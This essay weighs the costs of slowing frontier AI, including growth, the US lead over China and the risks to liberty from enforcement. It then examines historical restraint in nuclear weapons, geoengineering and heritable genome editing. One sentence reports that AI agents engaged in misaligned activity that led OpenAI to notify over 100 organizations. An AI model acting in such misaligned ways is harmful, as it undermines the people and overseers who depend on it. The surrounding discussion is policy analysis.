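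Bostrom summarizes a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. People who are already comfortable gain little from a second doubling of their income, so they should risk little for it. The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer. For rich countries, growth alone is therefore a rather weak reason to accept the risk, and much of the argument's strength comes from the medical benefits.

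Rules on using AI may slow growth more than rules on training it. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander cites Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required schools, hospitals and businesses to check every year whether the AI they used for decisions discriminated against anyone. Alexander thinks a rule like this could scare small organizations out of using AI at all, while a safety test at a trillion-dollar company would barely affect those organizations.

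### The American lead

Alexander wrote the essay mainly to work out whether safety rules would make America lose its lead over China. He considered the leading bills of the time, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and started with the cost of testing models for catastrophic risks. He estimated that two nonprofits that did similar tests had annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that a company would spend $25 million on the same work and at least $25 billion on training GPT-6, so testing would add about 0.1 percent to the cost. People at AI companies told him that delay, staff and added complexity would bring the increase closer to 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for likely future rules, such as independent audits and location checks on chips.

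Alexander put America's AI computing power at ten times China's. If the rules added 2 percent to the cost of training, America's effective advantage would fall to about 9.8 times. He thinks a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, so on the same scale the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

Chip exports could make a far bigger difference. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, 10 times as much if it continued, and only about twice as much if Nvidia could sell its advanced chips freely in China. He thinks safety rules might help America, because they push companies to protect their models from theft and could make smuggled chips easier to trace.

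In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of this but not with the conclusion. He thinks a rule burdens a company mostly through the time people spend coordinating with one another, which doesn't show up in a testing budget. For example, Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but he argues that it slows the company by far more than 2.5 percent. He also expects rules to discourage talented young researchers and to grow stricter over time.

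Krishnan doesn't measure how much the lawyers slow Facebook down, so his example shows only that Alexander's estimate could be too low. The point about talent is also doubtful, because a commenter on his post reported that many strong researchers they knew wanted to build AI carefully and had moved to Anthropic from other companies or universities.

The difference between a 2 percent and a 20 percent slowdown would still matter. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Assuming an American slowdown didn't slow China at all, a seven-month lead would last about 29 years if American progress slowed by 2 percent, about three years if it slowed by 20 percent, 14 months if it slowed by half, and seven months if it stopped. Alexander's estimate covers disclosure and testing, not the stronger measures that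 Amodei proposed in 2026.

More recent estimates of the gap are similar. In November 2026, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that it could reach nine. The gap looks smaller when measured by performance. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead. But two models can score almost the same on a test and still be months apart, especially if the test is easy for both.

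Parrack thinks America's real advantage is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China (Wang's figure is seven). Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. If their models were equally capable, the American laboratory could do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match its rival's pace with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety work and customers. On this view, America can give up some of its lead in models because it keeps the computing power to speed up again.

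The advantage in chips should also last longer than a few months. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The Carnegie Endowment is more cautious because power grid limits, permit rules and political opposition are making data centers harder to build in America. Parrack adds that a lead means little if China can steal American models, and sees a slower pace as a chance to improve security.

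China may also care about a different kind of lead. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are mainly trying to spread AI through industry, health care and government. If they are right about what matters, a country with slightly worse models and many more robots could come out ahead, and limits on frontier training would hardly affect the result. Krishnan warns against relying on China's current priorities. The head of DeepSeek has said he believes in superintelligence, and Beijing can redirect money quickly when its priorities change.

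People want America to lead partly because they fear what an authoritarian government would do with the best AI. Anthropic predicts large-scale automated repression if such governments take the lead. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this danger, since permanent authoritarian rule might be bad enough to justify accepting some extra risk from AI. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* argues that the United States can have safety and keep its lead, provided it seriously pursues matching restraint from China.

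### Liberty and enforcement

Slowing AI could also threaten liberty in democracies. A strict worldwide ban would need an enforcer, whom people might not be able to remove from power.

Uranium has only two main uses, bombs and power plants, so governments can control it without watching everyone who uses electricity. Because AI chips have many more uses, inspectors would have to examine a lot of legitimate computing to be sure that nobody was training a forbidden model. Whoever directed the inspectors could also cut off companies, universities or political opponents from computing they needed.

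Bostrom lists a drift toward totalitarianism among the ways a pause could go wrong. He also warns that if enforcement stops every country from developing AI, a temporary pause may turn into a permanent ban. Looser enforcement avoids that but lets development move elsewhere.

Carlsmith wants governments to be able to restrain AI, but one of his main worries is that doing so could concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve a product without making it, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Rival countries have no neutral regulator they would all trust with their secrets. They might end up with a single international AI project, or with one military power enforcing the rules, and the enforcer would then also control the most powerful AI. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms "extremely scary".

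The problem would get worse over time. If the computing power needed for a given model kept falling sixfold each year, a project that took 100,000 chips today would take about 460 after three years and 13 after five. Inspectors could start with a few enormous data centers but would eventually have to search ordinary offices. A ban would probably delay this by slowing progress in algorithms. The threat to liberty is therefore a much better argument against a permanent ban than against the year or two that Amodei wants.

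Unrestrained AI could also concentrate power, because a company or government that got far ahead might use it to escape the usual checks. A slowdown would give other institutions time to prepare. Carlsmith suggests that even countries that don't fear losing control of AI might join an agreement to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. He also suggests dividing oversight among several bodies, requiring transparency and setting expiry dates. These measures would make gradual abuse harder, although a government determined to stay in power could ignore an expiry date.

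Suppose a rule lowers the chance of extinction by *d* and raises the chance of lasting tyranny by *t*. The rule is worthwhile if *d* > *wt*, where *w* is how bad the tyranny would be compared with extinction. For someone who thinks tyranny would be half as bad, a five-point cut in the risk of extinction justifies up to ten points of extra risk of tyranny. Some people would set *w* above 1, because a permanent tyranny could cause enormous suffering. But *t* has to be the net change in risk, so if unregulated AI is more likely than the rule to produce a tyranny, *t* is negative and protecting liberty is a reason to regulate.

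### What doing nothing costs

A fair comparison also includes what happens without the rule. Carlsmith complains that some opponents of slowing AI admit that humanity might need a slowdown to survive, but have no plan for that case except to die. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also end medical progress, growth, the American lead and liberty, so all four belong on both sides of the comparison.

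Smaller failures also cause delays. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release set OpenAI back weeks to months in 2026, and that the company notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might lose little time overall if it prevented such setbacks. Alexander also thinks a light rule now could prevent a harsher one after a disaster, and gives aviation after September 11 as a precedent.

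Caution can also kill people, as critics say closing nuclear plants has done. But the harm depends on the rule. Audits like those in Illinois barely delay training, so anyone who opposes them on the grounds that they would delay a cure for cancer has to explain how.

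## What past cases can and cannot show

Critics of regulation cite the closing of nuclear plants as an example of caution that killed people, while supporters cite it as proof that a country can turn down a valuable technology. Both could be right, because whether a country can turn down a technology is a separate question from whether doing so causes harm.

### What one case can settle

One clear case of restraint working disproves the claim that it never works. In a clear case, somebody was able to build a technology and had good reason to, a rule or decision stopped them, and nobody else built it instead. The technology doesn't have to resemble AI, since "never" covers every technology.

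The claim that restraint rarely works is much harder to test. It concerns a rate, so a historian would need a fair sample of all attempts to hold back a tempting technology, including the failures. Nobody has such a sample, and without one historians cannot tell whether ten known successes came from twelve attempts or a thousand.

The Mechanize founders' rule, that restrictions fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, falls somewhere between these claims. One successful restriction would refute it, but only if people at the time expected the technology to offer such advantages. Backfire and jeopardy arguments usually concern a particular regulation, and an old case can show how that regulation might do harm but not that it will.

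Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz answers the common objection that the two technologies are too different by arguing that many uses of the analogy don't depend on similarity. In Hatz's view, nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides examples of policies that won't work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study it, but they don't help much with prediction. Someone who expects an AI treaty to succeed because a nuclear treaty did still has to show that the two are alike in the ways that mattered.

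### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, surveyed possible cases of restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some were long delays. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

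Others are technologies that somebody planned and then abandoned. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee canceled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had started or considered.

Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than people at the time often expected, and better than self-interest alone would predict. He thinks this should temper pessimism about AI but not make anyone highly optimistic. His list of cases is less encouraging than its length suggests, because he finds that only a few were driven by treaties, reputation, public pressure or genuine concern about risks. People went without the flying shuttle, for example, only because they hadn't thought of it.

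AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases in which an actor could expect to capture substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that wouldn't directly affect that actor. This should exclude inventions that were useless or cost too much. It also excludes people who held back to protect themselves, which is a drawback because it would rule out a company that held back for fear of losing control of its own AI.

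The group has investigated three cases. The values below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value passed up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and local opposition, often after accidents |
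| Human challenge trials, for Covid-19 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Caution by ethics review boards |

Geoengineering, in this case, is spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts the direct cost at only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Scientists treated the subject as taboo until the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen wrote about it in 2006. They had been publishing one or two papers a year, which rose to more than 50 by 2009. But researchers tried twice after 2010 to arrange outdoor experiments and had to give up both times, and governments seem unwilling to use an untested method. The study concludes that preventing research can prevent use.

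That conclusion is plausible, but the incentive to use geoengineering was much smaller than the table suggests. By the study's own estimate, a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the worldwide figure. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws together the lessons of all three cases, Rick Korzekwa isn't surprised that nobody has used geoengineering yet, because global warming hasn't become very expensive. The case is better evidence that opponents can stop research than that governments will refuse something they badly want.

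The AI Impacts study compares the use of nuclear power in countries that had access to the same technology. France gets 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. Italy held a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. American regulators kept tightening safety rules, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. The study concludes that "technological development is not inevitable", but because France did build reactors, the evidence shows much more about whether a given country will use a technology than about whether anyone will.

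The estimated value also depends on what the reactors would have replaced. Suppose the United States moved a fifth of its electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power that cost $20 less per megawatt-hour. It would save $16 billion a year and avoid the deaths that coal smoke causes. If the reactors replaced natural gas, the direct saving would be close to zero.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) traces three major attempts to organize them. Britain went ahead, but regulators had already approved several vaccines by then. Scientists disagree about how much was lost. *Strategic and scientific contributions of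 human challenge trials for vaccine development: facts versus fantasy* (Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) describes an intense and polarized debate about what the trials could contribute.

Even if the trials would have saved many lives, Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by finishing sooner. Korzekwa says this uncertainty over who could capture the value is the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. The real temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. He still thinks the cases show that social norms can hold a technology back, especially when regulators enforce them. He also noticed that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good, which helps explain how they can turn down such large benefits.

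### Bias in both directions

Maas argues that history makes restraint look rarer than it is. People remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, but mostly overlook weapons that were planned but never built. When historians do come across one, they may assume that it could never have worked and that its inventors knew this.

The opposite mistake is to count every abandoned invention as a case of restraint. Most inventions fail without a rule to stop them, because they don't work, cost too much or lose to something better.

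Either bias can greatly change the estimated success rate. Suppose people try to stop 100 valuable technologies and succeed with 40. If historians remember nine in ten of the technologies that were built but only one in four of those that were stopped, they will know of 54 failures and 10 successes, a success rate of 16 percent. If they remember every case but also count 30 worthless inventions as successes, they will find 70 successes in 130 cases, or 54 percent.

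Electric cars show how hard it can be to tell whether people held a technology back or it didn't work well enough. Maas counted them among the technologies that cultural preferences delayed. In his account, they had about the same share of the American market as gasoline cars in the 1900s, then declined as buyers came to see gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring. When he posted the essay on a forum, one reader found this deeply implausible and blamed the batteries, whose energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another replied that the two explanations were connected, since people thought of electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter trips and didn't need cranking by hand.

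The skeptic's battery explanation seems stronger. A car with a short range is worse for touring regardless of what people think of its driver, and the explanation also fits the revival of electric cars once batteries improved. But the second reader was right that preferences can affect engineering, because manufacturers would have had more reason to improve the batteries if more people had bought electric cars. Either way, no government or company decided to hold the technology back, so the case provides little evidence about regulation.

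Plans and forecasts from the time can help show whether a technology was restrained or failed on its own. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000, so officials plainly didn't regard reactors as a dead end. Nuclear power's share has stayed at about 20 percent since the late 1980s. Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the three AI Impacts cases, cites the projection in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), where he argues that regulation could stop AI while the rest of society carried on as usual.

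A reader of Heninger's essay complained that his list of stopped technologies left out failed attempts to stop one, which tend to involve things people can make cheaply and without detection. The same problem affects the AI Impacts project, whose researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then pick a promising one to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds.

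Restraint can also end after a historian has counted it as a success. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* criticizes the American government for now fast-tracking nuclear development to power AI data centers. Heninger says most of his evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. That is more than long enough to be relevant to the year or two Amodei wants, but it doesn't show whether a ban could last for centuries.

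### Kennedy's warning about the bomb

In March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1963), he was haunted by the feeling that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then raised the possibility of as many as 25 in the 1970s.

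It didn't happen. China tested a bomb in 1964 and India tested a device in 1974, and most historians think Israel had the bomb by then too. That makes seven countries with nuclear weapons in 1975. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's weapons, counts nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

In 1963, Kennedy warned that there might be as many as 25 nuclear states if the test-ban talks failed. Later that year, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all tests except those underground. Kennedy was also arguing for a treaty, so he had reason to dwell on the worst case. The gap between his figure and today's nine is therefore an unreliable measure of what arms control achieved, though its supporters often treat it as one.

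*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found that most predicted too many nuclear powers. One likely reason is that forecasters paid too much attention to which countries could build a bomb and too little to which ones wanted to. If the forecasts were too high from the start, the gap between forecast and outcome exaggerates the effect of nonproliferation treaties.

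Under the main treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that only North Korea has left, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This impressive record partly reflects who joined, because countries that wanted the bomb could refuse to, as India, Pakistan and Israel did.

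Researchers have tried to separate the treaty's effect from other influences, such as military rivalries and access to nuclear technology. A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, lists 13 quantitative studies with conflicting results. It discusses whether the question is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that no analysis of the available data can answer it.

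American protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and nuclear programs were expensive. Kennedy's warning may even have helped prevent the spread it predicted, by alarming governments into acting. But lack of interest can't be the whole explanation, because some governments started programs and then gave them up. South Africa built six bombs before dismantling them.

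So the forecast is good evidence against the claim that every country able to build a decisive weapon will do so, but much weaker evidence about how many countries the treaties stopped. No one prevented the bomb from being built in the first place, which matters if one dangerous AI system would be enough to cause a disaster. The record could also get worse. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons relatively successful so far, but examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as countries that might build them.

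### Four questions for each case

The nuclear example suggests four questions to ask of any restriction, including those on heritable genome editing, biological weapons and supersonic flight.

1. Who objected to the restriction at the time, and on what grounds? Objections invented afterward don't show what people expected.
2. What did the objection predict? A prediction with a date or a number is the easiest to check.
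3. What happened to the restricted activity?
4. What besides the restriction could explain the outcome?

The third question has five main answers, and a single restriction can produce several of them in different places.

| Outcome | Example | What it suggests about the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Italy closed its nuclear plants | Counts against inevitability, at least where the activity stopped |
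| Delayed | The Tokugawa shoguns' controls held back gunmaking in Japan for about two centuries | Counts against the claim that a rule changes nothing, but not against eventual arrival |
| Redirected | After 1963, the treaty's members tested bombs underground | The technology survived in a form that spread less fallout |
| Displaced | Chinese companies rented restricted chips abroad | Supports inevitability, or backfire if the new site is dangerous enough |
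| Continued in secret | The Soviet Union kept making biological weapons | Supports inevitability, or backfire if secrecy increased the danger |

None of these outcomes settles the jeopardy argument. Italy stopped using nuclear power, but whether that did more good than harm depends on what replaced it and how much safer Italians became.

The fourth question is usually the hardest, because nobody can rerun history without the rule. The best substitute is a comparison with a similar place that didn't adopt it. France and Italy could buy much the same reactors, so the difference between them probably has more to do with politics than engineering. A worldwide ban that everyone obeyed would leave no country to compare, and historians would have to rely on what people had planned to build before the ban.

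## Heritable human genome editing

Heritable human genome editing means altering the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos and then starting a pregnancy, so that the child can pass the changes on to later generations. There is almost no unrestricted country to compare with those that restrict it. No country has a law that explicitly permits it, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it anyway in 2018, and at least two American companies are working toward it now.

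### Body cells and embryos

Doctors already edit somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction. An edit that goes wrong harms one patient, who is unlikely to pass the mistake on. The usual tool is CRISPR, which scientists first adapted for editing in 2012. It cuts DNA at a chosen point, and the cell repairs the cut, ideally by copying a corrected sequence that the scientists supply. American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes how doctors in Philadelphia changed a single letter of DNA in the liver cells of a boy born in 2024 with a rare metabolic disorder.

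To edit an embryo, a clinic would inject the editing tool into an egg along with the sperm. In theory, one injection could correct every cell in the future child's body. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive, estimated in 2024 that this might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Somatic gene therapies often cost millions per patient.

The hard part is checking the result, because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, and CRISPR often edits some cells but not others. In such an embryo, called a mosaic, the tested cells may be correctly edited when others are not. If the unedited cells grow into the liver, for example, an edit meant to prevent liver disease may do nothing.

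Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can avoid it by screening embryos and implanting a healthy one. When both parents carry one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a 75 percent chance of being free of the disease. The chance that four embryos will all have it is (1/4)^4, or 0.4 percent. Screening fails completely only when every embryo must inherit the disease, as when both parents have two faulty copies.

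### Calls for restraint, 2015 to 2025

Some prohibitions are older than CRISPR. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) cites a 1997 Council of Europe convention as an example of the broad Western consensus against changing the human germline (the reproductive cells and the DNA they pass on).

In March 2015, amid rumors that somebody had edited human embryos, two groups of scientists published appeals a week apart. Lanphier and Urnov, with three co-authors, asked their colleagues in *Nature* to stop modifying embryos even for research. They worked on somatic therapies and, according to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*, feared that a public outcry would hold those therapies back. Baltimore, Berg and colleagues (2015), in *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification*, strongly discouraged clinical use but supported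 open research. A table in *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* lists two more responses from that year: the International Society for Stem Cell Research also called for a moratorium on clinical use, and the US National Institutes of Health refused to fund any gene editing in embryos.

American, British and Chinese academies then held a summit in Washington. On December 3, 2015, its organizers concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was broad agreement in society that the particular use was appropriate. Their statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), supported laboratory research as long as nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy, and recommended revisiting the question of clinical use regularly.

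None of these statements had legal force, but Congress soon added a rider of roughly 100 words to the annual federal spending bills. For about a decade, the rider has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering proposals for clinical studies with edited embryos. In practice, this makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States, but the ban will lapse if Congress stops renewing the rider.

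Expert opinion was already softening by then. In 2017 a report from the US National Academies suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for certain serious diseases. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* points out that the report neither recommended going ahead immediately nor called for a moratorium. The German Ethics Council noticed the change, which *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* describes as a move from "impermissible" until the risks are known to "permissible" if the risks are known.

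In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. According to the Science History Institute, news came on December 30, 2019 that a Chinese court had convicted him of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. He told The New York Times in January 2026 that the babies were healthy, but nobody has independently evaluated them, according to Zimmer (2026).

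In March 2019, the births prompted Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Feng Zhang and other scientists from seven countries to call for a global moratorium until governments could agree on an international framework. MIT Technology Review reported that they thought five years might be appropriate and that compliance would be voluntary. Jennifer Doudna, who developed CRISPR with Charpentier and had joined the 2015 appeal, did not sign. She told Scientific American that the time for a moratorium had passed and that the world needed requirements with consequences for anyone who broke them. According to The Transmitter, a new World Health Organization committee proposed that editing studies be listed in a registry and that journals refuse to publish unregistered studies.

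In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies and found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it. The Guardian (2026) reported that 70 countries had laws against it.

The five-year moratorium suggested in 2019 would have ended in 2024. In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organizations, including the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which Lanphier had chaired ten years earlier, called for another ten years. They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take much longer than a decade.

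### The companies

By 2025 at least three American start-ups were interested in editing embryos for use in pregnancies. Two have closed, and the founder of one has started another start-up.

| Company | Position in 2026 | Where it works or considered working |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Researching whether editing can be safe | United States, perhaps the United Arab Emirates |
| Origin Genomics | Launched in March, research only | United States only |
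| Manhattan Genomics | Closed after a dispute between its founders | United States |
| Bootstrap Bio | Stopped operating in late 2025 | Perhaps Próspera, Honduras, for trials on adults |

Preventive's investors include Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A Wall Street Journal reporter told KQED that Preventive was looking at the United Arab Emirates because embryo editing is legal there. A country can allow scientists to edit embryos in a laboratory without authorizing a pregnancy, so the reporter's account may be consistent with the finding that no country explicitly permits heritable editing.

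Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, now runs Origin Genomics. Origin Genomics promised in its launch announcement to follow federal and state regulations. But the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie hopes to get around the federal prohibitions with state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to experimental treatments.

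### Predictions that nobody could stop it

People called the technology inevitable before anyone had used it. Fortune's *How to have the perfect child* (2017) states flatly that "enhanced humans are inevitable", but treats the standards and protections people adopt as the question that matters, which is an argument for regulation. Tie, who was once married to He Jiankui, told Kleeman that the technology was unstoppable (*‘There is no way to stop this’*, 2026). He Jiankui himself has defended his experiment by citing its purpose, HIV resistance, and the children's health.

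Neither claim of inevitability came with a date, so neither can be proven wrong. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, gave a timeline at a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025. Berry suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and thought that, with enough money, "you could probably get this done" in 12 to 24 months, which would be June 2027 at the latest. That same month, Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, estimated that the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients.

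He Jiankui's experiment proves that voluntary appeals could not stop every scientist, but rules may still have made a difference. If they hadn't, other scientists would probably have followed once he had shown that an edited embryo could become a baby, yet nobody else has announced such a birth in the eight years since.

Other edited children could have been born without the public knowing. The twins are known because He Jiankui announced them, and an edited child looks like any other. A private project with a handful of patients might escape notice for years. A business would find it much harder to stay hidden because it has to attract customers and investors, so the rules have probably done more to prevent an industry than to prevent every attempt.

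### Secrecy and foreign clinics

The rules may have made the one known experiment worse, because a scientist who expects a refusal has good reason to avoid reviewers. Reviewers would surely have asked why healthy embryos needed a risky edit against a virus that people can avoid in other ways. There is no proof that the edits protected the children.

But the rules would have backfired overall only if this experiment did more harm than all the experiments the rules prevented, which seems unlikely. In 2020, Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, tried using CRISPR on embryos to repair a gene that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the entire chromosome. A few fertility clinics openly selling the same technique could easily have harmed more than three children.

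The evidence of displacement consists mostly of plans. Preventive considered the Emirates, Bootstrap Bio considered Próspera, and Berry recommended going abroad in general. These plans support critics' expectation that companies will look for permissive countries, but none has led to a known pregnancy. Origin Genomics decided to stay in the United States.

Moving abroad also doesn't free a company from every restriction. The Broad Institute, a research center that licenses two of the newer editing techniques, forbids licensees to use them on the human germline. A company that ignored these terms would have trouble selling its service openly or raising money from cautious investors.

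South Africa has pulled back from what might have been a more permissive policy on heritable editing. Its research ethics council included a section on the practice in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns. A national consultation began in October 2026, with no decision made on whether to allow the practice. One country is limited evidence, but this doesn't look like the start of a competition to attract embryo-editing companies.

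The refusal to pay for research has had a more definite side effect, which is to give a company with an interest in choosing children's traits more influence over the research. The federal government doesn't fund research on human embryos, so Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos, will support the next stage of Egli's work. Nucleus already offers parents predictions about height and intelligence, and it has advertised on the New York subway with the slogan "have your best baby".

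Britain has avoided the American side effect. British law forbids pregnancies from edited embryos, but the University of Cambridge (2026) reports that the charity Wellcome and the publicly funded Medical Research Council helped pay for its work on edited embryos. The side effect comes from American funding policy, and a government can ban these pregnancies without adopting that policy.

### What patients lost

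Harrington thinks that editing embryos, if it proves safe, "could be one of the most important health technologies of the century" (quoted in Piquard, 2026, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*). If Harrington is right, a long prohibition could sacrifice large health benefits.

But very few families have no other way to have a healthy, genetically related child. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass a disease to every embryo. IVF, in which clinics fertilize eggs in a laboratory, accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023, so editing would be essential for roughly one in every 8,000 IVF births. Without editing, the United States would lose fewer than 120 healthy births over ten years, even if editing had been safe from the start.

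Other countries may have more to gain from editing. A 2020 report by American and British academies estimated that as many as 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassemia. In sub-Saharan Africa, there might be thousands of couples certain to pass on mutations that cause sickle cell disease. These couples would need access to IVF before editing could help them.

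Amato would eventually extend editing to people who produce few embryos. Suppose one parent has a single faulty gene that gives each embryo a 50 percent chance of disease. If the couple has only two embryos, there is a one in four chance that both are affected, and they may then need another expensive round of IVF. Editing could spare them that. But clinics would have to edit before they could test, so they would also inject the healthy embryos.

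Somatic therapies have reduced the loss by treating people after birth, but they aren't a perfect substitute. A 27-year-old man died in 2022 from an immune reaction to the virus that carried a CRISPR therapy into his body. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* explains that patients whose disease has been treated can still pass on the mutation. If two people successfully treated for sickle cell disease have children together, all their embryos will inherit it. Success with somatic therapy could therefore increase demand for heritable editing.

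Lanphier and Urnov had made a jeopardy argument in the other direction, that editing embryos would provoke an outcry and endanger somatic therapies. He Jiankui did provoke that outcry, but American regulators approved the sickle cell treatment five years later. The prompt condemnation and his prison sentence may have protected the field, or the public may have already understood the difference between the two kinds of editing.

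The clearest medical harm from the American rule is that it also blocks a different procedure, mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a little DNA of their own, and faults in it can cause severe disease. The procedure gives an embryo healthy mitochondria from a donor. Britain and Australia allow it, but American clinics can't offer it without new legislation. The stem cell society explicitly exempted the procedure from the moratorium it proposed in 2015, and a narrower American rule could have done the same.

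Critics also object that the rules restrict liberty. Donrich Thaldar, a South African law professor, argues that the country's constitutional protection of reproductive choice should extend to heritable editing, so the government would have to justify any restriction. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, replies that one family's choice can put pressure on others. A parent who has suffered racial discrimination, for example, might feel obliged to change a future child's skin color.

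Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the group that organized the Berkeley meeting, raises a more unusual objection. He thinks AI will probably destroy the world and hopes that a more intelligent generation could prevent it. Even if editing could raise intelligence, a child conceived at the end of 2026 would not turn 20 until 2047, which is far too late if AI is as dangerous as he believes.

### Safety and demand

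The rules may deserve less credit than their supporters give them. Embryo editing may be rare because it doesn't work well enough and few people need it.

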